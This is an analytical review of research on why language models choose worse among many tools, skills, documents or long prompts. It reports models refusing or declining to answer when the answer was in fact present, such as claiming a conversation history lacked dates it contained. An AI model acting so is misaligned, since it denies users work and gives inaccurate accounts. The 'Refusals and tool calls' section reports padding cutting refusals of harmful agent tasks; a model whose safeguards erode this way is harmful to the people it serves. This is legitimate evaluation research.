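Reshuffling averaged only 54.4% accuracy across five sets of random orders, with a standard deviation of 1 point. This is lower than the accuracy of a single pass, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so it's unclear whether reshuffling helps. The gain from regrouping doesn't prove that there is a size error, since regrouping can also help a fixed-noise chooser whose errors change from one comparison to the next.

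### Similar tools and skills

Software agents choose from long lists of tools (functions such as a calendar search) or skills (written procedures for a type of task). Their accuracy also tends to fall as the list grows. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) reports that accuracy drops by 10 to 16 points when a model is given 100 tools instead of 10, even though the longer list almost always includes a suitable one.

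How much the options resemble one another matters at least as much as their number. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) tested this with artificial skills and two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. When all 20 skills in a library were clearly different, both models always chose the right one. When the 20 skills formed ten pairs with similar descriptions, such as calculating a sum and computing an average, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points. Both libraries had 20 skills, so the number of options can't explain the drop.

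Newer models have the same weakness. In *SkillCoach* (2026), models looked through a library by listing, searching and reading skills, then selected the ones a task required. The score, F1, is highest when a model selects all the right skills and no others. With 50 wrong skills in the library, the scores were:

| Model | Unrelated wrong skills | Very similar wrong skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
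| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.70 | 0.46 |

A model whose judgments of each option were equally noisy at every list length would also make more mistakes when given more tempting options. The drop in accuracy is therefore evidence that the choice became harder, not that the length of the list itself caused errors.

A tool can also mislead a model by being right for the task but wrong for the current step, as Babu and Iyer (2026) point out in *ToolChoiceConfusion*. For example, an agent asked to move a dentist appointment has to search for the appointment before it can use the tool that updates events. Their test menu of 100 tools includes both premature tools like this and near-duplicates.

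Adding many tools may do little harm if they are easy to reject. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested an Alibaba model on ToolBench, a public collection of tools. Accuracy fell from 92.4% with 15 tools to 78.2% with 640. A Luce chooser fitted at 15 tools would have dropped to 21%, and a Gaussian one to about 59%. The model did better than both, most likely because few of the 625 added tools were plausible.

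They found a similar pattern when a search system first narrowed a catalogue of 3,616 tools to a shortlist of the most relevant ones. When the right tool was on the shortlist, the model chose it 87.6% of the time from 5 tools, 82.9% from 15 and 81.0% from 50. The strongest competitors were probably already in the shortlist of 5, as in the ranking test by Repantis and colleagues.

### Is there a threshold?

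Li argues that accuracy stays high up to a certain library size and then falls sharply, much as human performance falls when people have too much to keep in mind. In the main experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose correctly more than 90% of the time from up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time from 200. Li fitted the curve

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\alpha}{1 + (N/\kappa)^{\gamma}}$$

where α is the accuracy in small libraries, κ is the size at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how steeply it falls. The fitted κ was 83.5 for GPT-4o and 91.8 for GPT-4o-mini.

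This curve resembles the Luce formula, which can be rewritten as 1/(1 + (N − 1)/w). When α and γ both equal 1, the two are nearly identical, and κ is the right answer's weight. A value of κ therefore isn't evidence of a capacity limit, because every Luce chooser has a list length at which its accuracy has halved. The more informative parameter is γ, which was 1.72 for one model and 1.56 for the other, meaning that accuracy fell more steeply than under the Luce formula.

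The way Li built the libraries may explain the steeper fall. The full library had 200 skills, with five variants in each of 40 categories, and Li sampled the smaller libraries from it at random. A model that always found the right category but couldn't tell its variants apart would have to guess among those in the library, and its expected accuracy would be about 61% with 50 skills, 39% with 100 and 20% with 200. Li's fitted curves give roughly 70%, 43% and 20%. Li wrote each task to match only one skill, so a perfect chooser wouldn't need to guess, but the close agreement suggests that near-duplicates could produce most of the apparent threshold.

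Li also varied the length of each skill's instructions, from about 30 tokens to about 300. This made no clear difference to accuracy, even with 150 skills. Like the results for short and long options on MIMIC, this result suggests that the amount of text was not the main problem.

*SkillCoach* estimates how many wrong skills it takes to degrade newer models' choices by adding up to 50,000 real skills to the library. It counts a model as degraded once its F1 score falls by at least 0.10 and doesn't recover in larger libraries. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached this point with about 26 wrong skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 45, GPT-5.5 with 55 and Opus 4.7 with 194. With 50,000 skills added, GPT-5.5 still selected at least one right skill in 40% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 60%.

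These thresholds are probably much less exact than they look. The success and failure rates that *SkillCoach* gives for large libraries are all multiples of 10%, so each may be based on only ten test requests. The models also searched the library instead of reading it all at once, so their errors may come from poor searches as well as poor choices. Still, the results suggest that some newer models can handle far larger libraries than others.

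The number of skills at which accuracy drops probably varies between libraries. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) notes that it depends on the search system, the length of the descriptions and how much the skills overlap. GPT-4o was 20% accurate with 200 near-duplicate skills, while the Alibaba model was 78% accurate with 640 tools. The models differ, but the difference between the two sets of options may matter more.

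### When the model calls no tool

Agents can also fail by not choosing anything. In the cloud study by Li and colleagues, the share of requests for which the model refused to call any tool rose from 8% to 19% as the tool list grew. The researchers had built a commercial system that shortens tool lists, so they had an interest in showing that long lists cause problems.

Competition between options explains this rise less easily than it explains a fall in accuracy. If a model gave each option, including "no tool", a fixed score plus an independent error and picked the highest total, adding options could not make it pick "no tool" more often. The rise therefore rules out this kind of model, but only if the requests were the same for short and long lists.

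Fixed scoring is still possible, because a model might call its preferred tool only when that tool has a clear lead over the others. That lead shrinks as competitors are added, so the model would refuse more often even if it scored every tool exactly as before. The length of the tool descriptions could also be the cause. For one Alibaba Cloud service, the descriptions of 120 tools took up more than 166,000 tokens in some models.

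Refusals can also increase in short lists with brief descriptions. *SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents libraries of 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills, with the right one always included and the others chosen at random. The agents saw only each skill's name and a short description, and had to open a file to read the rest. Accuracy dropped as the library grew from 1 to 10 skills, especially for weaker models, but changed little after that. In most failures with the larger libraries, the agent opened no skill at all, and it rarely opened a wrong one.

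Neither a gradual increase in competition among skills nor a capacity limit near 90 skills explains this pattern well. Having only one skill in the library may hint that the skill is needed, and that hint disappears once there are ten.

The software that runs the agent also affects how often a model opens the right skill. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 32% of tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code and 65% in OpenAI's Codex, while GPT-5.5 did so in about 97% in both. When Han and colleagues put the skill's full text in the prompt from the start, models used the right skill more often, and those that had rarely opened it improved the most. This made little difference to how well models followed the skill's instructions once they had started using it.

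## Does a longer prompt change a decision when the options stay the same?

A longer prompt can change a decision even when every option stays the same, but the size of the effect varies greatly between models and tasks. Lin and colleagues found only small losses in their padding test. Other researchers used longer padding, placed it elsewhere or filled it with misleading text, and several found much larger losses.

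### Padding between a problem and its question

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, split short problems into the information needed to solve them and the question, and put irrelevant tokens between the two. They used four tasks: exam questions with four options (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), short programming problems (HumanEval), and adding up three variables from a list of 50. The problems never changed, so a harder choice can't explain a drop in accuracy.

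A model might fail because it can't find part of the problem in a long prompt. Du and colleagues tested this by asking two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to copy out each problem word for word. When essays extended the exam problems to 30,000 tokens, Llama copied 970 out of 1,000 perfectly, about as many as without the essays, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24 points. The copying was a separate run, so Llama may not have retrieved the problem correctly while solving it. But in one example with 25,000 blank spaces, a model correctly worked out that a variable equalled 100, then concluded that the variable's value was unknown.

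The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. At 30,000 spaces, Llama still lost 48 points on adding variables and Mistral lost 30 on mathematics. They then went further and blocked all attention to the padding, which gave these accuracies:

| Task | Llama: no padding | 7,500 tokens | 30,000 tokens | Mistral: no padding | 7,500 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
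|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 97.0% | 62.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 55.0% | 32.0% |
| Mathematics | 86.1% | 82.8% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 59.7% | 49.4% |
| Exam questions | 62.8% | 46.9% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 46.3% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 35.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.3% | 26.9% |

Dispersion can't cause these losses, because each softmax runs over the same tokens as in the short prompt. The only difference is the distance between the problem and the question. Both models accept inputs of this length, but their training may have included few cases where the answer depended on something 30,000 tokens earlier. Du and colleagues also suspect that training covers some positions much better than others. However, blocking the padding may have caused some of the loss, because a long gap with nothing in it is itself an unfamiliar input. Llama lost 50 points on programming when the padding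 was blocked and only 19 when it could attend to blank space.

Another version of the test put the blank space before the whole problem, which kept the problem and its question together. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. Distance between the two parts can't explain these losses, but dispersion could, because every later token can attend to the blank space. The two tests seem to reveal two different problems, one caused by distance and the other by the extra tokens that attention has to cover, although Du and colleagues attribute all the losses to input length alone.

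The larger closed models of the time were mostly more robust. With 30,000 spaces between the problem and the question, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 still added the variables perfectly. On exam questions, GPT-4o's score fell by 1.0 point and Gemini's fell by 3.9. In mathematics, GPT-4o's score fell by 7.0 points, while Gemini's rose by 6.2.

Claude's accuracy on exam questions fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so Claude probably often failed to give a valid answer. This result is less reliable than the others because the paper calls the model Claude 3.5 in one place and Claude 3.7 in another and gives identical figures for two of its four tasks.

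### Copying out the evidence first

As a remedy, Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant information, then solve the problem in a new prompt containing only that information and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the original prompt, this raised Mistral's math accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% when the original prompt contained no essays, so about 6 of the 31 points gained may be unrelated to length.

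The gains were smaller for GPT-4o on RULER, a standard test of long inputs. Copying first added 0 to 4 points on two sets of questions with inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The method works only if the model copies the right information. For the open models, retrieval failures made it worse than answering directly, so Du and colleagues didn't report RULER results for those models.

### Padding that competes with the answer

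In many tests of long prompts, a model must find one fact, the "needle", in a long text, the "haystack". In *Context Rot* (July 2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber reported results for 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. They found that in all of their experiments, accuracy fell as inputs got longer. They work for Chroma, which sells retrieval software and would benefit if developers gave models short, selected inputs.

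In one experiment, Hong and colleagues varied how closely the needle matched the question in meaning. They wrote eight needles for each of two questions and measured each needle's similarity to its question, where 1 would be a perfect match. The scores ranged from 0.445 to 0.775 for one question and from 0.521 to 0.829 for the other. In short texts, the better models found even the weakly matching needles, but accuracy on these fell fastest as the text grew.

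Hong and colleagues conclude that length caused the decline, because the question and the needle stayed the same. But a longer haystack also adds candidates, since any of its sentences could be the answer. A fixed-noise chooser would show the same decline, because it would miss a weakly matching needle more often as the number of sentences grew. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by using blank space, which can't be mistaken for an answer.

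The results for distractors are harder to explain by competition. For example, one question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and one of its distractors contained the best advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Distractors also lowered accuracy more in longer texts, even when their number stayed the same.

For a fixed-noise chooser, distractors should reduce accuracy less as the text gets longer. They change the outcome only when the needle would beat everything else in the text but loses to a distractor, and more text makes such cases rarer. Suppose a Luce chooser gives the needle a weight of 100 and the four distractors a combined weight of 20. With no other competitors, the distractors reduce accuracy from 100% to 83%. If the rest of the text also has a weight of 100, they reduce it only from 50% to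 45%. Hong and colleagues found that the loss grows with length, which suggests that the models score the sentences differently in longer texts. But they present this result in charts without overall rates, so it's hard to tell how strong the evidence is.

All 18 models were also more accurate when Hong and colleagues shuffled the sentences of the haystack. One might expect the opposite, since a needle should stand out more in a coherent essay, and the researchers have no explanation for the result. Shuffling changes neither the length nor the set of competing sentences, so these two factors are not enough to predict accuracy.

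The topic of the haystack had a less consistent effect. In a collection of essays, models found needles on an unrelated topic more easily than needles that blended in. In a collection of research papers, whether the needle blended in made almost no difference, even though the unrelated needles stood out more there by the same measure of similarity.

Hong and colleagues also tested 306 questions about past conversations. The models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. The Claude models had the largest gap, mainly because they more often declined to answer. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates of two events, although it did.

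### Does the position of the information matter?

The 2023 paper *Lost in the Middle* found that models used information best when it was near the beginning or end of a long prompt. Hong and colleagues placed their needles at 11 different positions and found no notable difference between them. But when models had to copy up to 10,000 repeated words with one different word among them, they were most likely to put the different word in the right place when it came near the start, especially in long sequences. In this task the output grew with the input, so errors could also build up as the models wrote.

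Position effects therefore seem to depend on how the model uses the information, since copying a sequence requires information about position but finding a sentence that matches the question doesn't.

### Refusals and tool calls

A longer prompt can also change whether an agent carries out a task. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Refusals Fail* with AgentHarm, a collection of harmful and harmless tasks that require several tool calls. A well-behaved agent should refuse the harmful ones. The researchers used the easiest versions of the tasks, which have step-by-step instructions, and added up to 200,000 random tokens after the task.

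The refusal rate of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, rose from about 5% to about 40%. The refusal rate of xAI's Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and fell to roughly 10% according to the paper's abstract, or roughly 40% according to its text. GPT-5's refusal rate was very high and didn't fall at any length tested. DeepSeek-V3.1's fell slightly with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, then rose as the input approached the model's limit.

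Most of the agents also became worse at the tasks themselves. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok's fell to zero. Grok's score on harmful tasks also dropped sharply, so it didn't complete more of them even though it refused fewer. DeepSeek lost only about 10 points on harmless tasks. The paper reports this loss at 200,000 tokens of padding but lists the model's limit as 128,000, so the length the model processed is unclear.

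An agent that refuses more often isn't necessarily safer. Hadeliya and colleagues think a model may sometimes refuse for reasons other than its safety training, for instance because it has lost track of what to do. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, while its ability to complete tasks continued to decline.

The position and content of the padding also mattered. In both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok, padding did less damage before the task than after it. An ordinary chat resembles the milder case because the newest request follows the history, while an agent that works for hours on one instruction builds up its record of steps after the instruction. For GPT-4.1-nano, fiction did the least harm, followed by encyclopedia articles on the topic and then random tokens. Descriptions of other tasks did the most harm, possibly because they give the agent other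 things it could do. None of the padding was an agent's own record of its work, which might have a different effect.

### Declining to answer

Newer models also decline to answer more often as the input grows. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint by a single author without peer review, tested five models on an invented encyclopedia. Some questions contained a false statement, such as a star's diameter with the wrong number, and asked whether it was right. A model could correct the error, agree with it, or reply that it had too little information. The share of replies that declined to answer was:

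| Model | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% | 70% | 90% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 6% | 32% | 22% | 58% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen 27B | 1% | 0% | 13% | 36% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 4% | 10% | 9% | 15% | – | – |

Agreement with the false statement was at most 8.3% in every condition. The models never invented an answer in 5,760 replies to questions about facts missing from the text. The shift was therefore towards not answering rather than answering wrongly.

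This shift occurred despite good retrieval. At 64,000 tokens, all five models still answered at least 98% of simple factual questions correctly, but Haiku declined to answer 70% of the questions that contained a false statement. A developer who tested only retrieval at this length would have missed the change.

Length may not be the only cause. The encyclopedia grew from 34 entries to 8,779, so longer inputs also contained more facts that a model could confuse with the right one. Refusals still rose when Eliav asked the same 20 questions at every length. Harder questions therefore cannot explain the rise, but more competing facts could.

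Formatting could matter more than length. At the nominal 128,000-token level, Haiku's accuracy on simple questions was 38% in plain text and 82% to 87% in the other three formats. Plain text was the shortest of the four, at about 94,000 tokens, compared with 118,000 for the same facts with headings and bullet points. But at the longest level, Sonnet 5 did better with plain text (87%) than with headings and bullet points (67%). In about three quarters of its errors with headings and bullet points, it replied that it had too little information.

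### More instructions or more text?

Eliav also tested how well the models followed instructions, but varied the number of rules instead of adding irrelevant text. Each model wrote a short essay under 10 to 160 rules, such as including or avoiding certain words. Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of its essays with 10 rules, 24% with 40 and none with 80. The other four models were also at or near zero by 80 rules.

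Part of this decline is inevitable, because each added rule is another chance to fail. If Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably as in the 10-rule essays, and its errors had been independent, it would have written a perfect essay 60% of the time with 80 rules. The actual decline was much steeper, which could mean that the model handles each rule worse when there are many. But the rules also make one another harder to follow, since an essay of limited length has to fit in more required words. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a longer prompt makes a model less likely to follow a fixed set of instructions. Hadeliya and colleagues provide better evidence for that, because they kept the step-by-step instructions the same.

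The position of the rules also mattered, but its effect differed between models. When 160 rules were moved from the system prompt, which sets a model's general behaviour, to the user's message, the share of rules followed rose by 6.6 percentage points in Haiku and fell by 8.7 points in Gemini. The move made no clear difference in Sonnet 5.

### Have newer models solved the problem?

Developers often report results on MRCR v2, which hides several similar requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the reply to a particular one. In the version with eight such requests, the number of closest competitors stays fixed as the conversation grows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of its September 2026 model, gives scores for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For earlier models, allthings.how reports figures from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Opus 4.7,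 R&D World gives Google's for Gemini 3 Pro, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* gives one for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Model | Score on shorter inputs | Score on the longest inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 18.5% (1 million tokens) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% (128,000) | 26.3% (1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% (256,000) | 78.3% (1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% (256,000) | 32.2% (1 million) |
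| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000–512,000) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% (256,000–512,000) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) |

Scores from different companies are only roughly comparable, because each company reports its own results and the lengths and settings differ. OpenAI, for example, lists each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort. R&D World notes that Google switched to the harder version with eight requests, so older scores are hard to compare with newer ones.

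Still, Astra's results suggest that the best models can now retrieve information reliably at lengths where models from 2025 mostly failed. Progress hasn't been steady, since Opus 4.7 was better at programming than Opus 4.6 but did far worse here. The table doesn't cover the latest generation, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer models after Astra.

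Retrieval losses now mostly appear at greater lengths than before. Small open models lost accuracy within 7,500 tokens in tests by Du and colleagues, while all five models Eliav tested recalled facts almost perfectly up to 64,000 tokens. It's less clear whether other decisions have become as robust. Sonnet 5 declined to answer far more questions at 512,000 tokens than at 2,000, and a high MRCR score doesn't show whether a model would refuse, call a tool or follow instructions the same way at every length.

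### Why padding tests disagree

Padding can cause the same model a negligible loss or a severe one depending on the task, so different training lengths can't be the whole reason why some padding tests find large losses and others almost none. Lin and colleagues and Du and colleagues both tested Llama-3.1-8B with about 7,500 tokens of padding. In the first study, it lost at most 8.5 points. In the second, with attention to the padding blocked, it lost 3 points in mathematics, 16 on exam questions and 35 when adding variables. The loss was largest when adding variables, perhaps because the model has to pick three exact values out of 50 and one mistake makes the sum wrong.

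The content and position of the padding can also hide or exaggerate a loss. Lin and colleagues repeated a neutral passage, but a model could mistake padding that resembles the answer for the answer itself. Padding can also increase the distance between an instruction and the point where the model acts on it. A test that includes neither kind of padding may find little loss in a model that does badly with a real document or a long record of its own work.

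Tests with short padding may also miss failures that begin only with longer padding. Grok 4 Fast accepts 2 million tokens, but its scores collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens of padding. Its results with different kinds of padding also became more alike in that range, which suggests that the amount of padding mattered more than its content. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained such models mostly on short sequences. But they reached Grok through an outside service, so they couldn't fully separate the model's behaviour from the effects of any filters the service added.

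Qwen3 is one of the few models whose original context length is known. Hong and colleagues used YaRN to extend these models from 32,768 tokens to 131,072, so their longest tests went well beyond the original length. With most closed models, outsiders can only look for such a boundary by giving the model several unrelated tasks with increasing amounts of padding. If accuracy drops at about the same length in all of them, a limit in training is a likely cause, but if it drops at a different length in each, the difficulty of the task or the content of the padding is more likely.

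## When do fixed-size contexts and staged comparisons help?

If a policy works well only at certain input sizes, its users can try to keep every input within that range by padding short inputs, cutting long ones or splitting the candidates across several model calls. These methods can remove a size mismatch, but most either discard information or add new chances of error. Some also raise the accuracy of policies that have no size error.

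### Padding with a mask

Computers process a batch of inputs fastest when they all have the same shape, so software pads each input with empty items until it has, say, 16 positions. A mask, like the router's, then gives the empty items a weight of exactly zero. Unlike the irrelevant text in the previous section, this padding has no effect on the model's calculations, and the policy still needs only one call.

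Masked padding fixes the shape of the arrays but not the number of real items. In the first worked example, A's weight stays at 0.665 after masked padding to 16 items. Without the mask, 13 empty items with logits of 0 would reduce it to 0.31. Averages must also exclude the empty items. A router trained on 100 customers therefore treats 20 customers and 80 masked blanks exactly as it treats 20 customers alone, and makes the same mistakes. Replacing the blanks with copies of real customers would bring the number up to 100, but several stops would then share a location, which is also unlike the training problems.

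### Truncation

Truncation discards any input beyond a limit. It needs only one call, and its typical error is to remove something the decision depends on.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IntentTwin*, measured how much a cut can cost. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It had to predict an online shopper's next action from the pages and actions so far. Each step came with 16 candidate actions, one of them the real one, so random guessing would be right 6% of the time. The adapter trained on prompts of up to 2,048 tokens. They then tested it on 992 steps and changed only the maximum prompt length:

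| Token limit | 256 | 384 | 768 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right action | 38.0% | 37.4% | 43.4% | 9.7% | 74.5% |
| Right type of action | 95.9% | 96.1% | 88.4% | 85.5% | 98.1% |

The number of candidates stayed at 16, so it can't explain the losses. But the cuts removed information as well as tokens, so the results don't show how the adapter would handle a complete prompt of 1,000 tokens. An adapter trained at the shorter limits would have helped separate the effects of lost information and shorter length.

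The adapter did worse with 1,024 tokens than with 256. Missing information doesn't easily explain this, because the longer prompt contains everything in the shorter one if both are cut from the same end. Where the prompt is cut may matter more than how much is removed. In another comparison, the same adapter scored 68.5% with left truncation, 11.0% with right truncation and 71.8% when the prompt kept both its beginning and its end.

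All the figures in the table come from a single training run. Over three runs, the average was 74.0% at 2,048 tokens and 37.4% at 384, so the drop at 384 is reliable. The collapse at 1,024 may be specific to one adapter.

### Sliding windows

Zhang, Hofstätter and colleagues (2023), in *Rank-without-GPT*, describe how listwise rankers usually move their overlapping windows through a long list. With windows of 20 and steps of 10, a ranker orders 100 documents as follows:

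1. The model ranks the documents at positions 81 to 100.
2. The best 10 move up and join the 10 documents directly above them, and the model ranks these 20.
3. The window keeps moving up by 10 places until it reaches the top of the list.

This takes nine calls, which must run one after another. A relevant document near the bottom must rank in the top half of eight windows in a row to reach the last one. If its chance of doing so is 95% in each window, independently, its chance of reaching the last is only 66%. A document that starts at position 25 has to rank in the top half of just two windows, so its chance is 90%. Each window also passes on only 10 of its 20 documents, so if 15 are relevant, five of those are not passed on.

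Zhang and colleagues compared the positions of relevant documents before and after a windowed ranker reordered them. Many documents were "trapped" and moved up only within their first window or the next. A model that scored each document separately did not show this pattern. The trapping matters less to users who need only the best few results, because the windowed ranker still filled its top 20 from a wider range of starting positions than the other model did.

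Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly (2024), in *Top-Down Partitioning for Efficient List-Wise Ranking*, start from the top instead:

1. The model ranks the first 20 documents, and the tenth becomes the pivot.
2. The remaining documents form groups of up to 19, and the model ranks each group together with the pivot.
3. Documents that beat the pivot join the nine that ranked above it, up to a limit of 20.
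4. The model ranks these finalists.

For 100 documents, this takes about seven calls. Five of them can run at the same time, so there are three rounds of waiting instead of nine. The table gives results for RankZephyr, the ranker discussed earlier, on two sets of test queries. The scores are nDCG@10:

| First search | Top 20 only | Sliding window | Top-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, 2019 queries | 0.625 | 0.707 | 0.681 |
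| Keyword search, 2020 queries | 0.628 | 0.722 | 0.723 |
| Learned search, 2019 queries | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.780 |
| Learned search, 2020 queries | 0.795 | 0.802 | 0.805 |

After the better search, ranking only the first 20 documents worked almost as well as covering all 100. The keyword search left more of the relevant documents further down, and both longer methods helped there. The top-down method can fail when the pivot is a poor document, because too many irrelevant documents then beat it and take up places among the finalists. Parry and colleagues found that raising the limit on finalists partly fixes this but requires more calls.

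Both methods can give the ranker a list of a different size from those it was trained on. With 100 documents, the last group in the top-down method has only four documents and the pivot. A ranker trained only on lists of 20 might leave documents out, as the fixed-size version of RankZephyr did with windows of 10. Training on windows of varying size as well could prevent this.

### Shortlists

To make a shortlist, a fast search method scores all N candidates and the software keeps the best K. The policy then picks from those in one call. The final choice can be wrong because the right candidate is missing or because the policy prefers another one:

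$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{right candidate on the list}) \times P(\text{chosen, if on the list})$$

A longer list raises the first factor and usually lowers the second. Repantis and colleagues measured both with 370 software functions and 120 requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to choose exactly one function from each shortlist:

| Shortlist | Right function on the list | Chosen, if on the list | Correct overall |
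|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Adaptive, 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The adaptive lists came from a small learned policy that goes down the search ranking and decides after each function whether to stop. In training, the policy earned a reward only if the list contained the right function, and the reward was larger for shorter lists. Repantis and colleagues emphasise that Claude chose better from these shorter lists. The fixed list of five still did better overall, but by only two requests out of 120.

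The rates in the third column also overstate the harm from crowding, because they cover different sets of requests. A short list tends to contain the right function only when the request was easy for the search, and such requests may also be easier for Claude. On the 23 requests where the search ranked the right function second to fifth, Claude chose it 76.8% of the time when it was on an adaptive list and 60.9% of the time from the fixed list of five. But the adaptive lists contained it only 62.3% of the time, so they led to a correct choice about 48% of the time, compared with 61% for the fixed list.

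Lengthening the shortlist from five functions to 50 might not improve accuracy. In a similar test with the same functions, a shortlist of 50 contained the right one 90.8% of the time. To match the 73.3% achieved with five, Claude would have to pick the right function about 81% of the time when it was on the list. The Alibaba model in the cloud study achieved about that rate with 50 tools.

The best length also depends on the quality of the search. On another collection, a keyword search ranked the right tool first only 33% of the time, so the adaptive policy showed about 81 of the 100 tools. With a search based on meaning, it showed about two. On a third collection, where each list came from 50 candidates, a fixed list of five tools included the right one more often than the adaptive lists did (64.7% against 61.9%). But when the right tool ranked sixth to twentieth, the fixed list always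 missed it, while the adaptive lists included it 16.7% of the time.

*The 99% Success Paradox* studies the same trade with documents. (The drop of 10 to 16 points mentioned earlier came from this test, so it concerned documents and not tools.) A language model had to match queries to topics with the help of retrieved newsgroup posts:

| Search method | At least one relevant post: 10 posts | 100 posts | Model's accuracy: 10 posts | 100 posts |
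|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 94% | 100% | 66% | 50% |
| Learned | 95% | 100% | 68% | 58% |

The size of the drop is uncertain because each accuracy was measured on 50 queries and has a standard error of about 7 points. The prompts with 100 posts were also about ten times as long, so prompt length and the number of posts changed together.

About one post in twenty was relevant to a given query, so 100 random posts would include a relevant one 99% of the time. The perfect retrieval score for long lists therefore doesn't show how good the search was. The paper extends this argument to tools. If four of 58 tools suit a task, a random list of five contains at least one of them 31% of the time, and a list of all 58 always does. This calculation only concerns how selective the shortlist is, but a model that reads the descriptions well could still pick a suitable tool from the full list.

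A shortlist can also differ from the training lists in content, even when it is the same length. It contains the most similar candidates, while the training lists may have contained mostly candidates that were easy to tell apart. The router that received only the 100 nearest cities had this problem until its developers rescaled the map.

### Scoring each candidate alone

The policy can also score each candidate in a separate call and choose the one with the highest score. N candidates need N calls, which can all run at once, and adding candidates doesn't make any call longer.

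The final step still compares N scores, so accuracy falls with N as it does for any fixed-noise chooser. The Gaussian chooser fitted earlier to Llama-3.1-8B, with d′ = 3.1, finds the right answer among 160 candidates about 65% of the time, whether it scores them together or separately. Scoring every candidate twice and averaging would take 320 calls and raise this to about 94% if the two errors are independent.

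Separate scoring also prevents the model from comparing candidates directly. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) had two open models judge their own solutions to mathematics, programming and puzzle problems, and found that scoring several solutions together gave better rankings. In document ranking, separate scoring can do better. Zhang and colleagues compared their windowed ranker with a model of the same size that scored the same 100 documents separately. Separate scoring gave an nDCG@10 of 0.761 against the windowed ranker's 0.752 on one set of queries, and 0.762 against 0.717 on another. However, the two models had different training data, so the scoring method may not be the reason.

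### Staged comparison

With 160 candidates in 16 groups of 10, a staged comparison, or regrouping, takes 17 calls: one for each group and one for the final among the winners. The Luce chooser fitted earlier to Llama-3.1-8B, with w = 81, succeeds 34% of the time in one pass over the full list. In stages, the right answer has to win a group of 10 and then a final of 16:

$$\frac{81}{81 + 9} \times \frac{81}{81 + 15} = 0.90 \times 0.84 = 0.76$$

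The procedure more than doubles accuracy, even though the chooser scores every candidate the same way as before. The gain comes from the other groups, where 135 wrong answers lose to another wrong answer and are never compared with the right one. The same procedure raises the Gaussian chooser's accuracy from about 65% to 81%.

Other ways of spending the calls do even better under these assumptions:

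| Procedure for the Luce chooser | Calls | Candidates read in total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 1 | 160 | 34% |
| 16 groups of 10, then a final | 17 | 176 | 76% |
| Knockout in pairs | 159 | 318 | 91% |
| 17 full passes, most frequent pick wins | 17 | 2,720 | 98% |

Grouping has the advantage of barely increasing the amount of text to process. Voting over full passes is more accurate but requires processing about 15 times as much text. Every pass also uses the full list, so voting wouldn't remove a size mismatch.

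To remove a mismatch in the number of options, the groups in a staged comparison should match the sizes used in training. Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, do this with small language models trained on questions with 2 to 16 options. If a question has more than 16, their software shuffles the options and splits them into groups of at most 16. The two most probable options from each group advance, and the rounds continue until one group is left. A customer-service example with 41 options takes four calls, three for groups of 14, 14 and 13 options and one for the final six.

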